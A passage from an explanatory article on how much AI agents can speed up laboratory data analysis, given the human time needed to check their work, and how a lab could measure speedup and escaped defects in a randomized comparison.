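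The opposing argument is that checking takes 10 hours only with today's methods, and that laboratories can reduce that time. The most dependable way is to reuse parts of the checking work. Suppose six of the 10 hours are spent building tests, controls and a data contract, and four are spent reading. If the clinic spreads the six hours over ten similar analyses, each needs 4.6 hours of checking, and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 3.1 to 5.3. But the statistician can reuse old work too. If adapting last year's script takes 10 hours by hand instead of 40, the ceiling drops to 1.3.

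Better tools, such as an AI reviewer or a clear table of removed rows, could shorten the reading. If one of them halved the clinic's 10 hours, the ceiling on the speedup would rise to 5. The saving is real only if reviewers don't miss a larger share of defects, so the clinic would have to measure defects as well as hours.

A more reliable agent also needs less checking. If an error takes three hours to find on average, then by Lijo's formula for the best checking time, a tenfold drop in errors saves about seven of the clinic's 10 hours of checking and raises the maximum speedup to about 6.6 times.

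All three savings are greater for a laboratory that repeats the same kind of analysis many times. For a single trial like the clinic's, the maximum speedup is likely to stay small, at least until someone can check a new analysis without first understanding it.

### Running the comparison in a laboratory

A laboratory could measure its own speedup with a design like METR's. It would assign each planned analysis at random to an agent or a person and log the hours spent on specifying, waiting, checking and repair. To avoid METR's selection problem, the scientists would have to commit to a complete list of analyses beforehand and finish all of them, including those they would rather give to an agent. An auditor would then inspect every result without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced it.

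Detecting a large difference in hours takes far fewer analyses than detecting a small one. About 20 analyses would be enough to detect a 2.6-fold speedup if their times varied as much as task times did in METR's first trial. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% difference with METR's design would require about 1,350 tasks.

Escaped defects are much harder to measure. The laboratory would need about 430 analyses in each group to reliably distinguish an escaped-defect rate of 5% from one of 10%, and most laboratories will never run that many. This may be why studies so often report hours but not errors. A smaller laboratory can use seeded errors to estimate how many real defects its check misses.
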